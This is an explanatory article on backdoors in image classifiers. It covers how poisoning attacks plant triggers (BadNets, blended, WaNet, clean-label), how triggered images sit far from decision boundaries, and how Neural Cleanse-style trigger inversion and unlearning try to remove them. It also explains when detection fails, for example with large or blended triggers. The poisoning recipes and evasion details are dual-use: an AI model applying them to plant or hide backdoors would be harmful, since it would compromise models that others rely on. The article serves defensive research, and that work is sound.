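# Removing Backdoors from Neural Networks by Analysing Decision Boundaries

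## What is a neural-network backdoor, and what counts as removing it?

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule planted by an attacker. When an input carries a certain mark, called the trigger, the network gives the output that the attacker chose. It works normally on every other input. The term comes from computer security, where a backdoor is code that lets an attacker into a system, for example with a secret password. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave one of the first demonstrations in deep learning. They trained a detector of US traffic signs that misread about 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the signs had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on them. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary signs would have found nothing wrong.

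Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers. To a classifier, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, or one point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. For each such point x, a classifier with ten classes computes ten scores, s₁(x) to s₁₀(x), and its prediction is the class with the highest score:

F(x) = argmaxₖ sₖ(x)

The scores change gradually as the pixels change, so the space of images divides into regions, each with one predicted class. Where two regions meet, the two highest scores are equal, and the set of all such points is the decision boundary. A gradual change to an image can alter its predicted class only if the image crosses that boundary. Training determines where the boundary lies by adjusting the network's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the labels of the training examples.

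### Planting the rule

Attackers who control the whole training process can tamper with the loss or edit the weights directly, but the usual method is to poison the training data. Take a training set of 50,000 small colour images in ten classes, 5,000 to a class, which is the make-up of the standard benchmark CIFAR-10. The attacker picks "aeroplane" as the target class, the class to which triggered images are to go. He takes 5,000 images, 10% of the data, from the other nine classes, paints a white square of 3 by 3 pixels into the bottom right corner of each, and changes their labels to "aeroplane". If m is a mask that equals 1 on the nine pixels of the square and 0 elsewhere, and v is the white pattern, then each poisoned image is

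x̃ = m·v + (1 − m)·x

The remaining 45,000 images are unchanged. Half of the images labelled "aeroplane" now carry the square, and no image with any other label does. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the training loss for such a set as two sums, one over the honest examples and one over the poisoned ones. The network learns to classify images by fitting the honest examples, and it learns the attacker's rule by fitting the poisoned ones, because only the square explains why a frog is labelled "aeroplane".

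Gu and colleagues used the same method on handwritten digits. They added digits with a bright mark in the bottom right corner to the training set under false labels, and the attack still worked when these images made up only 10% of the data. They also tested a single-pixel mark on all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in the worst case the network failed to give the attacker's label to only 0.09% of the marked images. Some filters in the network's first layer seemed to do nothing except recognise the mark.

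### Measuring it

Researchers describe a backdoored classifier by two rates. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered images from non-target classes that the model assigns to the target class. Suppose the test set for the aeroplane example holds 10,000 images, 1,000 per class. The counts below are invented, though the backdoored row is close to what published attacks achieve. Researchers usually call a backdoored model "purified" after applying a removal method to it.

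| Model | Clean images classified correctly (of 10,000) | Clean accuracy | Triggered non-aeroplanes classified as "aeroplane" (of 9,000) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 9,450 | 94.5% | 54 | 0.6% |
| Backdoored | 9,400 | 94.0% | 8,910 | 99.0% |
| Purified | 9,200 | 92.0% | 135 | 1.5% |

The ASR excludes the 1,000 real aeroplanes because "aeroplane" is the right answer for them, with or without the square. If they were included and the never-poisoned model got 950 of them right, its ASR would be (54 + 950)/10,000, or about 10%, and a clean model would look slightly backdoored. Even without them, its ASR is a little above zero because any classifier mistakes a few birds for aeroplanes, so the fair standard for a purified model is that small figure rather than zero.

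The ASR also doesn't measure whether a purified model classifies triggered images correctly. If the model labels a triggered image of a frog as a truck, and truck is not the attacker's target class, the attack has failed and the ASR falls, even though the label is still wrong.

### The attacks that recur

Tests of removal methods reuse the same few attacks. They include more than one because a method that works against a white-square trigger may fail against a subtler one. Most of these tests use "all-to-one" attacks, in which a single trigger makes the network assign inputs of every class to one target class.

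- Fixed patch (BadNets): the attacker overwrites the same few pixels of every image with the same pattern, as in the aeroplane example.
- Blended pattern: Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a semi-transparent pattern into face photographs, and needed only about 50 poisoned examples beside some 600,000 clean ones for an ASR above 90%.
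- Image warping (WaNet): Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bent each image with one fixed, smooth distortion, which fooled human inspectors in 38.6% of cases, against 8.7% for a patch.
- Reflection (Refool): the trigger in *Reflection Backdoor* (2020) is the faint reflection of another scene, like the one that a window pane adds to a photograph.
- Input-dependent trigger: Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained a generator that makes a different trigger for each image, and made sure that one image's trigger would not work on another.
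- Clean-label attack (SIG, Narcissus): the attacker puts the trigger only on training images that already belong to the target class and leaves their true labels alone, so that a person who looks through the data finds nothing mislabelled.

Clean-label poisoning is harder to carry out. When an aeroplane image with a white square in the corner is correctly labelled, the network can already predict the label from the wings, so training on the image does little to make it rely on the square. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) found that an arbitrary trigger was ineffective on CIFAR-10 unless the attacker added it to a very large share of the target class, such as 70%.

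Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) introduced the SIG attack in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*. They added a faint ramp of brightness to 30% of the training images of one handwritten digit, the target. When they added the same ramp to other digits at test time, the network classified between 49% and 73% of them as the target, depending on which digit was the target. A ramp twice as strong raised the range to between 77% and 88%. For traffic signs, they used a sinusoidal pattern because the busier images would have hidden a ramp.

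Zeng and colleagues replaced the arbitrary trigger with a computed pattern that pushes images towards the inside of the target class. Computing it requires examples of that class and some loosely related images, but no training data from the other classes. They altered 0.05% of the training data of Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class benchmark, and the resulting model classified 85.81% of triggered test images as the target class. Earlier clean-label attacks that poisoned the same share of the data achieved 1.72%.

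### Triggered inputs and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. For a model F and an input x, the attacker looks for a small perturbation δ such that F(x + δ) differs from F(x). An attacker who has access to the model's weights can calculate which pixel changes will raise a wrong class's score fastest. Otherwise, the attacker can query the model repeatedly and use its answers to choose further changes.

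Adversarial examples exploit weaknesses that a model can have without anyone tampering with it. Gu and colleagues describe them as "bugs in non-malicious models", whereas a backdoor is something an attacker has put in. The white square has almost no effect on a classifier that was never poisoned. It works on the backdoored one only because the training data tied it to a label.

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) describes several resulting practical differences between adversarial perturbations and backdoor triggers. An attacker usually has to compute a perturbation for each input, and its form depends on the model, whereas a single trigger can work on any input. The attacker can also choose what the trigger looks like, such as a pair of glasses.

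Universal adversarial perturbations are more similar to triggers, because a single pattern fools a model on many inputs. Gao and colleagues liken them to a "ghost" backdoor that is present even in a clean model. But the attacker cannot choose what the pattern looks like, and it usually succeeds less often than a planted trigger, especially when the attack targets a particular wrong class.

The distinction between ordinary weaknesses and planted backdoors is not perfectly sharp. Guo and colleagues describe attacks that compute a universal perturbation on a substitute model and then plant that same pattern as the trigger, so that an existing weakness and a planted rule reinforce each other. The Narcissus trigger is similar. This matters for removal because a defender who searches a model for perturbations that flip its predictions will find both ordinary weaknesses and planted triggers, and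 has to tell them apart or deal with both.

### What the defender has to work with

Some defenders have the poisoned training set because they trained the model themselves. They gathered the data from the web or from many contributors, and an attacker added poisoned examples to it. These defenders can search the set for the poisoned examples, remove them or correct their labels, and retrain the model.

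Other defenders have only the finished model and a small set of clean examples, often set at 5% of the size of the training set. They outsourced the training or downloaded a pretrained network from a public repository, and have never seen the training data. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives every removal method it compares 5%, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Defenders of either kind may not know which class is the target, what the trigger looks like, or whether the model has a backdoor at all.

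Training a new model from scratch on clean data would avoid the backdoor, but it is often impractical. A defender with 2,500 images cannot match the accuracy that the original model got from 50,000, and the gap is far wider for large pretrained models. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text and that Zhu and colleagues also use in their tests, was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Training also takes a lot of computation, which is why many people outsource it or download a model in the first place. Gu and colleagues wrote in 2017 of weeks of computation on many processors. Defenders who have the original training data would plant the backdoor again if they retrained on it unchanged.

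Retraining part of the network for a new task is also not enough to remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a US traffic-sign network with a backdoor and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs, but only 61.6% of those with the old trigger. For a network that never had the backdoor, the same trigger reduced accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%. A defender who has only a model and a few clean examples is left with unlearning, which is further training that aims to erase the backdoor and keep the ordinary performance.

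### Three meanings of "removed"

The simplest definition of removal is that the trigger no longer works. Guo and colleagues require that removal bring the ASR close to zero and leave clean accuracy about the same, a standard they call "harmless removal". Most published results take this form, and the purified model in the table above would pass if a two-point loss of accuracy is acceptable. Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves can run this test, but a defender with a suspicious model can't, because computing an ASR requires knowing the trigger.

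Under a stricter definition, the purified model must behave like one that was never poisoned, on triggered inputs as well as clean ones. Zhu and colleagues base their formal definition of complete unlearning on this idea. The triggered frog that is classified as a truck fails this standard. The trigger no longer works as the attacker intended, but it still changes the prediction, since a clean model would have predicted "frog". Checking this requires a clean reference model, which a researcher can train but a real defender does not have.

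Both of these standards concern only the model's current outputs. Two networks can give the same answers on every test image and still differ in their weights, and one of them may retain traces of the planted rule that a little further training or a well-chosen perturbation can revive. In the most demanding sense, then, a backdoor is removed only if nobody can bring it back more easily than they could create it in a clean model. Zhu and colleagues report that brief fine-tuning on data with a few poisoned examples pushed the ASR of purified models back above 80% in most cases, while clean models resisted the same treatment. The definition needs the comparison with a clean model because an attacker who can train any network on enough poisoned examples can give it a backdoor, whatever its history.

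## How does a planted backdoor change the distance to the decision boundary?

The boundary distance of an image is the size of the smallest perturbation found that changes the model's prediction for it. Size is measured as Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In a backdoored model, images with the trigger usually have a much larger boundary distance than clean images. A defender can measure an image's boundary distance without knowing what the trigger looks like.

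### The distance for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier the distance has an exact formula. Each class k has a list of weights wₖ, one for each input number, and a constant bₖ, and its score is

sₖ(x) = wₖ·x + bₖ

Suppose the classifier assigns x to class a. To change the prediction to class k, a perturbation δ has to close the gap sₐ(x) − sₖ(x). It reduces the gap by (wₖ − wₐ)·δ, and for a given length it does so fastest when it points in the direction of wₖ − wₐ, perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes. Each unit of length in that direction closes the gap by ‖wₖ − wₐ‖, the length of the difference between the weights. The distance to the boundary with class k is therefore the gap divided by this rate:

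dₖ(x) = (sₐ(x) − sₖ(x)) / ‖wₖ − wₐ‖

The boundary distance of x is the smallest dₖ among the other classes. If n is the class with the smallest distance, the shortest step to the boundary is

δ = (sₐ(x) − sₙ(x)) / ‖wₙ − wₐ‖² · (wₙ − wₐ)

A linear classifier has three classes with weights (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and no constants. For the input x = (1, 1), the scores are 2, 1 and −1, so the classifier picks class 1. The weight differences are (−2, 1) for class 2 and (−2, −1) for class 3, and both have length √5, or about 2.236. Dividing each score gap by this length gives a distance of 1/2.236 = 0.447 to the boundary with class 2 and 3/2.236 = 1.342 to the boundary with class 3. The shortest step to the nearer boundary is (1/5)·(−2, 1) = (−0.4, 0.2), which moves x to (0.6, 1.2), where classes 1 and 2 both score 1.2. Any shorter perturbation leaves the prediction unchanged.

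Reversing the sign of the step, to (0.4, −0.2), would widen the gap from 1 to 2. *Burn* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on backdoor removal, appears to print the linear formula with this reversed sign. This is probably a mistake, since the paper's formula for deep networks has the correct sign.

The class with the second-highest score is not always the nearest, because the score gaps can close at different rates. A gap of 3 that closes at a rate of 10 disappears after a step of 0.3, while a gap of 1 that closes at a rate of 2 disappears after a step of 0.5.

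### From weights to gradients

The scores of a deep network are not linear in the pixels, so no fixed list of weights gives the direction of the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, replaced the weights with gradients. The gradient ∇sₖ(x) lists how fast the score of class k rises with each pixel value at the point x. Close to x, the network behaves roughly like a linear classifier with these gradients as its weights. For an image that the network assigns to class a, the algorithm runs as follows:

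1. Compute the score and the gradient of every class at the current point.
2. For each other class k, estimate the distance as |sₐ − sₖ| / ‖∇sₖ − ∇sₐ‖, and let n be the class with the smallest estimate.
3. Move the point by |sₐ − sₙ| / ‖∇sₙ − ∇sₐ‖² · (∇sₙ − ∇sₐ).
4. If the prediction is still a, go back to the first step. Otherwise stop and add up all the moves.

The length of the total move is the estimate of the boundary distance.

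An example with one input number shows why the algorithm needs more than one step. Suppose the gap between the predicted class and its only rival is x² − 2, and the input is x = 2. The boundary is at √2, about 1.414, so the true distance is 0.586. At x = 2 the gap is 2 and its slope is 4, so the first step is 2/4 = 0.5 and leads to x = 1.5. There the gap is 0.25 and the slope is 3, so the second step leads to about 1.417. Further steps get closer to the boundary but never cross it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the final perturbation by 1.02, which is enough to move the input across. They point out that for two classes their method is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero.

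On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's length. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, needed perturbations of 12%.

DeepFool moves toward whichever boundary appears nearest at each step, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that this is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. The length of a perturbation that changes the prediction is only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

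*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) examined how much nearer the boundary is than DeepFool estimates. The smallest perturbation ends exactly on the boundary and meets it at a right angle. Many of DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images went past the boundary and still fooled the network after the researchers shrank them by several per cent. The success rate fell sharply only at about 90% of the original length. Many perturbations also met the boundary at a slant. Once DeepFool reaches the boundary, SuperDeepFool therefore keeps only the part of the perturbation that is perpendicular to the boundary at that point, then restarts DeepFool from there. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, this reduced the median perturbation from 0.15 to 0.10 but raised the number of gradient computations from 14 to 32. DeepFool's median estimate was thus about one and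 a half times SuperDeepFool's.

### Clean and poisoned examples compared

In *Burn*, Su and colleagues used the iteration above to measure the average distance to the decision boundary for 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned examples on each of three image benchmarks. They planted backdoors with seven attacks. The previous section described BadNets, the blended pattern and the input-dependent trigger ("Dynamic"). Of the other four, CL is a clean-label attack, LF puts the trigger in the low frequencies of the image, SSBA uses steganography to hide the trigger differently in each image, and TrojanNN optimises the trigger to strongly activate chosen neurons.

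| Examples | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.571 | 0.261 | 0.472 |
| BadNets | 1.116 | 0.795 | 2.417 |
| Blended | 1.227 | 0.913 | 3.391 |
| Dynamic | 1.047 | 0.877 | 1.907 |
| CL | 2.151 | 3.693 | 4.809 |
| LF | 1.312 | 0.690 | 3.131 |
| SSBA | 0.858 | 0.631 | 3.922 |
| TrojanNN | 2.812 | 2.650 | 4.588 |

The poisoned average distance is higher than the clean one in all 21 comparisons, with ratios from 1.5 for SSBA on CIFAR-10 to about 14 for the clean-label attack on CIFAR-100. TrojanNN and the clean-label attack have the two largest distances on every benchmark. This is expected for TrojanNN, whose trigger is designed to produce a strong response. A less visible trigger does not reliably mean a smaller distance. SSBA has the lowest poisoned average on both CIFAR benchmarks but the third highest on Tiny ImageNet.

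These numbers are best compared within a column, because the benchmarks differ in image size and number of classes, and each needs its own networks. The estimates also include DeepFool's error. If DeepFool overestimates the distances of clean and poisoned examples by the same factor, the ratios are unaffected, but its error might be larger for the poisoned ones, which it has to move farther. If only the poisoned examples were affected, an error of the size that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found could account for the SSBA result on CIFAR-10, but not for the much larger ratios elsewhere in the table.

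Averages also don't show how much the two groups overlap, which matters because the removal procedure in *Burn* ranks individual training examples by their distance to the boundary.

*Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by largely the same group, cites work by Rajabi and colleagues, who estimated distances by adding random noise to images instead of searching for the most damaging perturbation. They also found that triggered images were farther from a boundary than clean ones.

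### Where the perturbed images end up

The *Burn* experiments also recorded the label each image got after the perturbation. The labels of perturbed clean images were spread evenly over the classes. Most perturbed poisoned images returned to their original, correct label. For example, a frog image that the network had classified as "aeroplane" because of the trigger was classified as "frog" again. Su and colleagues plot this for 1,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 examples and say that most returned to their original label, but they don't give a rate.

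They also compared features, the list of numbers a network computes from an image before it scores the classes. Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. In the paper's illustration, a clean image and its triggered version had a similarity of 0.52. After the perturbation pushed the triggered version over the boundary, their similarity rose to 0.88. This single example doesn't establish how large the rise usually is.

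It may seem odd that a perturbation whose only purpose is to change the label should restore the right one. A toy classifier shows how it can happen. Let an image consist of two numbers: u, which is 1 for a frog and −1 for an aeroplane, and t, which is 0 without the trigger and 1 with it. Suppose that after poisoning, the score of "aeroplane" exceeds that of "frog" by

g = 5t − u

A clean frog, (1, 0), has g = −1 and is classified as a frog. A triggered frog, (1, 1), has g = 4 and is classified as an aeroplane. Since g changes by at most √(5² + 1²) = 5.099 per unit of distance, the triggered frog is 4/5.099 = 0.784 from the boundary. The formula for linear classifiers gives the shortest step to the boundary as (0.154, −0.769), which leads to (1.154, 0.231). This step removes 77% of the trigger and increases the evidence for a frog by only 15%. The cosine similarity to the clean frog rises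 from 0.71 to 0.98.

Only the trigger keeps this image in the aeroplane class, so the smallest perturbation that moves it out of that class works against the trigger, and the network then classifies the image as a frog. In *Burn*, Su and colleagues similarly suggest that the perturbation may disrupt the features the network uses to recognise the trigger, and that the network then classifies the image by the features of its real class. Their measurements fit this explanation, but the return of the original label doesn't prove it. A more direct test would compare the perturbation with the planted trigger, pixel by pixel or neuron by neuron.

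Pushing poisoned training images out of the target class cannot work for a clean-label attack, because those images are already labelled correctly and would end up with a wrong label.

### Clean images near the target class, triggered images deep inside it

Other research on backdoors seems to contradict the table. Neural Cleanse, a method for detecting backdoors, relies on the finding that small perturbations are enough to push inputs of other classes into the target class. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* about the features that enter a network's last layer. They look for the smallest single change to these features that moves all the clean examples into a given class. They expect this change to be unusually small for the target class because, in their view, training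 on poisoned data shifts that class's boundary towards the clean data. The target class thus seems to be unusually close to clean inputs, while the measurements in *Burn* show triggered images unusually far from any boundary.

One finding concerns the distance from a clean image into the target class, and the other concerns the distance from a triggered image out of it. In the toy classifier, the clean frog is 1/5.099 = 0.196 from the aeroplane class. Without the backdoor, the difference in scores would be g = −u and the distance would be 1. Poisoning has therefore brought the aeroplane class about five times closer to the clean frog, and has put the triggered frog inside that class, 0.784 from the boundary.

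The two effects are connected in any classifier, linear or not. Suppose the trigger changes an image by a length T, and the triggered image is at a true distance D from the boundary. All points within D of the triggered image then belong to the target class. A straight line from the clean image to the triggered one enters this region after a distance of at most T − D, so the clean image is at most that far from the target class. For a trigger of a given size, the deeper the triggered images lie, the closer the clean ones must be. In the toy case, T is 1 and D is 0.784, which puts the clean frog within 0.216 of the aeroplane class. Its actual distance is 0.196. The limit is guaranteed only for the true distance D, because a DeepFool estimate can exceed D and could make the limit too low.

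Model X-ray shows how the target class moves closer to clean images. It takes the plane through three clean images in the space of all images and lays a grid of 100 by 100 points over a part of it that extends well beyond the three images. It then colours each point by the class the model predicts. The method needs only these predicted classes, not the model's weights or scores. In a clean model, the classes of the three images cover large areas. In most of the backdoored models, these areas shrink and the target class surrounds them. Averaged over 20 planes, the target class covered 80 to 90% of the plotted area in some models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

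Su and colleagues turn the pictures into two numbers. One is the share of the plane that belongs to the classes of the three clean images. The other is the Rényi entropy of the shares pₖ of all the classes:

H = 1/(1 − α) · log Σₖ pₖ^α, with α = 10

The entropy H of the class shares is low when one class dominates the plane. If ten classes have equal shares, H is log 10, or 2.30. If one class has 85% of the plane and the others share the rest, H is about 0.18.

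To test these measures, they trained 20 clean models and 20 backdoored models per attack, across seven attacks, for every combination of benchmark and network. They report the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, where guessing would give 0.5. With the area measure on CIFAR-10, this probability was 1.000 for BadNets, 0.747 for BPP (an attack that slightly coarsens the image's colours), and 0.892 on average. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, the average was 0.978. The pattern is thus nearly universal for some attacks but only a tendency for others. It also grew stronger as the share of poisoned training data rose from 1 to 20%.

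Two attacks are exceptions. With WaNet, which bends the image, the areas around the clean images were larger than in a clean model. Su and colleagues suggest that the attack may make the model more robust on clean images. The entropy measure did not detect the blended pattern, and they think it likely that no shortcut to the target class forms with this attack. They did not test either guess. The blended pattern still fits the table from *Burn*, where its triggered CIFAR-10 images were on average about twice as far from the boundary as clean ones. Triggered images can evidently lie deep inside the target class even where the planes through clean images look ordinary.

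The even spread of labels in *Burn* is harder to reconcile with Model X-ray. If the target class surrounds the clean images, most perturbed clean images should land in it. The two results may concern different distances. DeepFool searches for the nearest boundary in any direction, which for many clean images could still be the one with a similar class, such as cats for dogs. The planes in Model X-ray extend far beyond the images, where the target class could dominate without being the nearest class. Measuring the distances from the same clean images to each class would show whether this explanation is correct.

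### Why the boundary can move at so little cost

Su and colleagues attribute the pattern in both papers to a shortcut, in which the network learns that the trigger alone is enough for the target label and no longer needs to rely on the object in the picture. *Burn* adds that triggered images gather in a region of their own, where the network assigns the target label with high confidence. The shortcut is the researchers' interpretation of the measured distances, labels and coloured planes. It is plausible, since the trigger does predict the label in the poisoned data, but neither set of measurements isolates it as the cause.

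A theory would also have to explain why clean accuracy barely changes when so much of the space changes hands. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, offer one based on how few training examples lie near a boundary. They describe each example by its features z, and each class by the average features of its examples, μ₁ and μ₂ for two given classes. Between the two averages they define a thin band:

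|(z − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2) · (μ₁ − μ₂)| ≤ ε

Points in the band are about equally far from both averages. Few real examples fall there, so there is little to counteract training on falsely labelled examples when it moves the boundary across the band.

Their central proposition is that if k examples from the band carry the attacker's label, the chance that the trained model fails to assign inputs from the band to the target class shrinks exponentially with k. The proposition also limits the loss of clean accuracy, which grows at most in proportion to the change in the model's weights. That change is small when poisoned examples are a small share of the data.

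The proof of the first part assumes that each poisoned example independently raises the target class's score relative to the original class's, by m on average. With k poisoned examples, the expected total increase is km, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent quantities, makes it exponentially unlikely that the actual increase is below half of that. The target class therefore leads by at least km/2 − ε with high probability. The second part assumes that only a small share of clean examples have nearly tied scores. A slight change in the scores can alter the prediction only for these examples.

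The lead of km/2 − ε grows with the number of poisoned examples, which would help explain why triggered inputs end up deep inside the target class rather than just across the boundary. But the lead is measured in scores, and the distance to the boundary also depends on how fast the scores change with the pixels, so the theory doesn't predict the distances in *Burn*.

The proof also rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the network's last layer is linear, which is true of most image classifiers. It assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction like a bowl. The loss of a deep network does not have this shape, and Feng and colleagues call this a strong assumption that they made to keep the analysis tractable. The proof also treats the effects of the poisoned examples as independent, although in real training each example acts on weights that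 the others have already changed. Finally, it assumes that the average push favours the target class.

The proposition shows that, in this simplified model, a few examples in a sparse region can move a boundary a long way with little loss of accuracy. Feng and colleagues report experiments that follow the exponential trend. Attributing the distances measured for BadNets or TrojanNN to the same mechanism is an extrapolation, because those attacks do not pick their poisoned examples from the band. The theory also gives no reason to expect WaNet to enlarge the regions around clean images.

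## Can a trained model reveal which class and trigger were planted?

Poisoning brings the target class closer to clean images, so a defender who has only the model and some clean examples can search for the class and its trigger. If one small change makes the model classify images of every other class as "aeroplane", and no change of similar size does the same for "frog" or "truck", then "aeroplane" is probably the target class and the change probably resembles the trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first method for this search, which researchers now call trigger inversion.

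A candidate trigger consists of a mask m and a pattern v, and the defender applies it with the same formula that the attacker used for poisoning, m·v + (1 − m)·x. The attacker chose m and v, while the defender has to find them. The entries of the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, so that the search can adjust them gradually by following gradients. For each class t, the defender minimises

Σₓ ℓ(f(m·v + (1 − m)·x), t) + λ·|m|

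over m and v. The first term is the training loss for the label t, summed over the clean images, and it is small when the candidate sends them all to class t. The second term adds up the entries of the mask, which is roughly the number of pixels that the candidate replaces. The weight λ sets how much a small mask matters. Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search to keep the candidate's success rate above 99%.

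The planted trigger already makes the network assign images from other classes to the target class. In the aeroplane example, the trigger's mask has size 9, so the smallest mask for "aeroplane" should be no larger than about 9. The other classes have no planted trigger, so a candidate for "truck" has to overwrite enough of each image to make the network classify frogs, birds and ships as trucks.

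### Testing for an outlier

The defender now has one mask per class and has to decide whether any of them is suspiciously small. Suppose the ten masks have sizes 12, 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 and 110. Their median is 82.5, and the median of their distances from it is 12.5. Multiplying this median absolute deviation by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data, and gives about 18.5. The smallest mask is 70.5 below the median, so its class has an anomaly index of 70.5/18.5, or 3.8. The defender flags this class because its index is above the usual cut-off of 2. The class with a mask of 60 has an index of only 1.2. The class with the largest mask has an index of 1.5, but the defender would not flag it even if its index were above 2, since only small masks are suspicious.

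Medians suit this test because an extreme value barely affects them. If the first mask had size 2 instead of 12, the median and the scaled deviation would stay the same. The standard deviation is less robust. It is about 26 in this example, mostly because of the first mask, so that mask is only 2.5 standard deviations below the mean.

### The results of 2019

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They backdoored four themselves, using a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger: a digit classifier, a traffic-sign classifier and two face recognisers, one for 65 people and one for 1,283. The other two were face recognisers for 2,622 people, which the inventors of the TrojanNN attack had backdoored with triggers covering 7% of the image. All six models had an anomaly index above 3, while their clean versions stayed below 2.

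The test flagged the true target class every time, but it also flagged 23 classes with no planted trigger in the model for 1,283 people and one in a TrojanNN model. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) describes a possible cause of such false alarms. A normally trained model can contain a "natural" backdoor. For example, if one person in a face dataset always wears the same unusual glasses, the glasses then work as a trigger for that person.

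To remove a backdoor, Wang and colleagues took a 10% sample of the original training data and added the recovered pattern to a fifth of the sample, leaving every label correct. They then trained the model on this set for one pass. For the 65-person model, they used all the training data because there was so little. For comparison, they retrained the same models on clean images alone.

| Model | Clean accuracy, before and after | ASR, before and after | ASR after retraining on clean images alone |
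|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.5%, 97.7% | 99.9%, 0.6% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 96.5%, 92.9% | 97.4%, 0.1% | 95.7% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.5%, 97.9% | 97.2%, 6.7% | 95.1% |
| Faces, 65 people | 95.7%, 97.4% | 97.0%, 6.1% | 93.3% |
| TrojanNN, square | 70.8%, 79.2% | 99.9%, 3.7% | 10.9% |
| TrojanNN, watermark | 71.4%, 78.8% | 97.6%, 0.0% | 0.0% |

For the four white-square backdoors, nearly all of the effect came from the recovered pattern. Ordinary retraining without the pattern almost destroyed the TrojanNN backdoors. Wang and colleagues suggest that these were fragile because the attack retunes a few specific neurons. The results are historically important, but they come from small, fixed triggers and from defenders who had twice as much clean data as most later tests allow.

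### When the recovered pattern is not the trigger

The search looks for any small change that works, so it may find something other than the attacker's trigger. In the digit model, the real square's mask had size 16 and the recovered mask had size 12. In the 65-person model, the sizes were 576 and 171. In the TrojanNN model with the square, the real trigger had size 3,481, while the recovered pattern had size 311, looked different and appeared in another part of the image.

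A pattern like this still shows that the model has a backdoor, but it can mislead a defender about how to remove it. Wang and colleagues also switched off the neurons that responded most strongly to the recovered pattern. In the same TrojanNN model, switching off 30% of the neurons in one layer reduced the recovered pattern's success rate to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested only the recovered pattern would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was mostly gone.

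Large triggers also weaken the outlier test. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on 32-by-32-pixel traffic sign images beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, the mask recovered for the target class was no smaller than the masks for the other classes. This size limit depends on how much change the other classes require. It was 18% of the image for digits and 39% for the 1,283 faces.

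A blended trigger has this problem even when it is faint. If the attacker mixes in a pattern at 20% opacity, the mask is 0.2 at all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, which adds up to about 205, compared with 9 for the small white square. The search might find a smaller pattern that exploits the same backdoor, but one may not exist. WaNet doesn't fit the formula because warping makes each pixel's new value depend on its neighbours. Input-dependent triggers don't fit it either, because a single m and v can't represent a different pattern for every image.

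Researchers have tried to get around these limits by searching the network's internal features instead of pixels. *UNICORN* (2023), for example, assumes that a trigger sets certain internal values, which produce the target label whatever else is in the image. But in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) plotted the features of images that UNICORN and a similar method reconstructed for an input-dependent attack. These were far from the features of real triggered images. In *DISTIL*, Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025) still criticise current methods for searching all possible pixel values under specific assumptions. Their own method searches with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and needs no clean data.

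### Reconstructing the trigger's effect

A defender may not need the trigger itself. In November 2025, Iwahana and colleagues proposed reconstructing only what it does to the network. Their target is the trigger-activated change, a measure that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2022. For a neuron i with output hᵢ, it is the average difference that the trigger makes:

TACᵢ = average over x of [hᵢ(x̃) − hᵢ(x)]

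where x̃ is x with the trigger added. Neurons with a large value carry the backdoor. A defender cannot compute it without triggered images, so Iwahana and colleagues estimate it from clean ones. They do this only for the features h(x) that enter the last layer, because whatever the trigger does earlier in the network has to pass through these features to affect the prediction.

The last layer is linear, with weights wₖ for class k. The smallest shift s that takes every clean example into class k is the solution to:

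minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (wₖ − wⱼ)·(h(xᵢ) + s) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every example xᵢ

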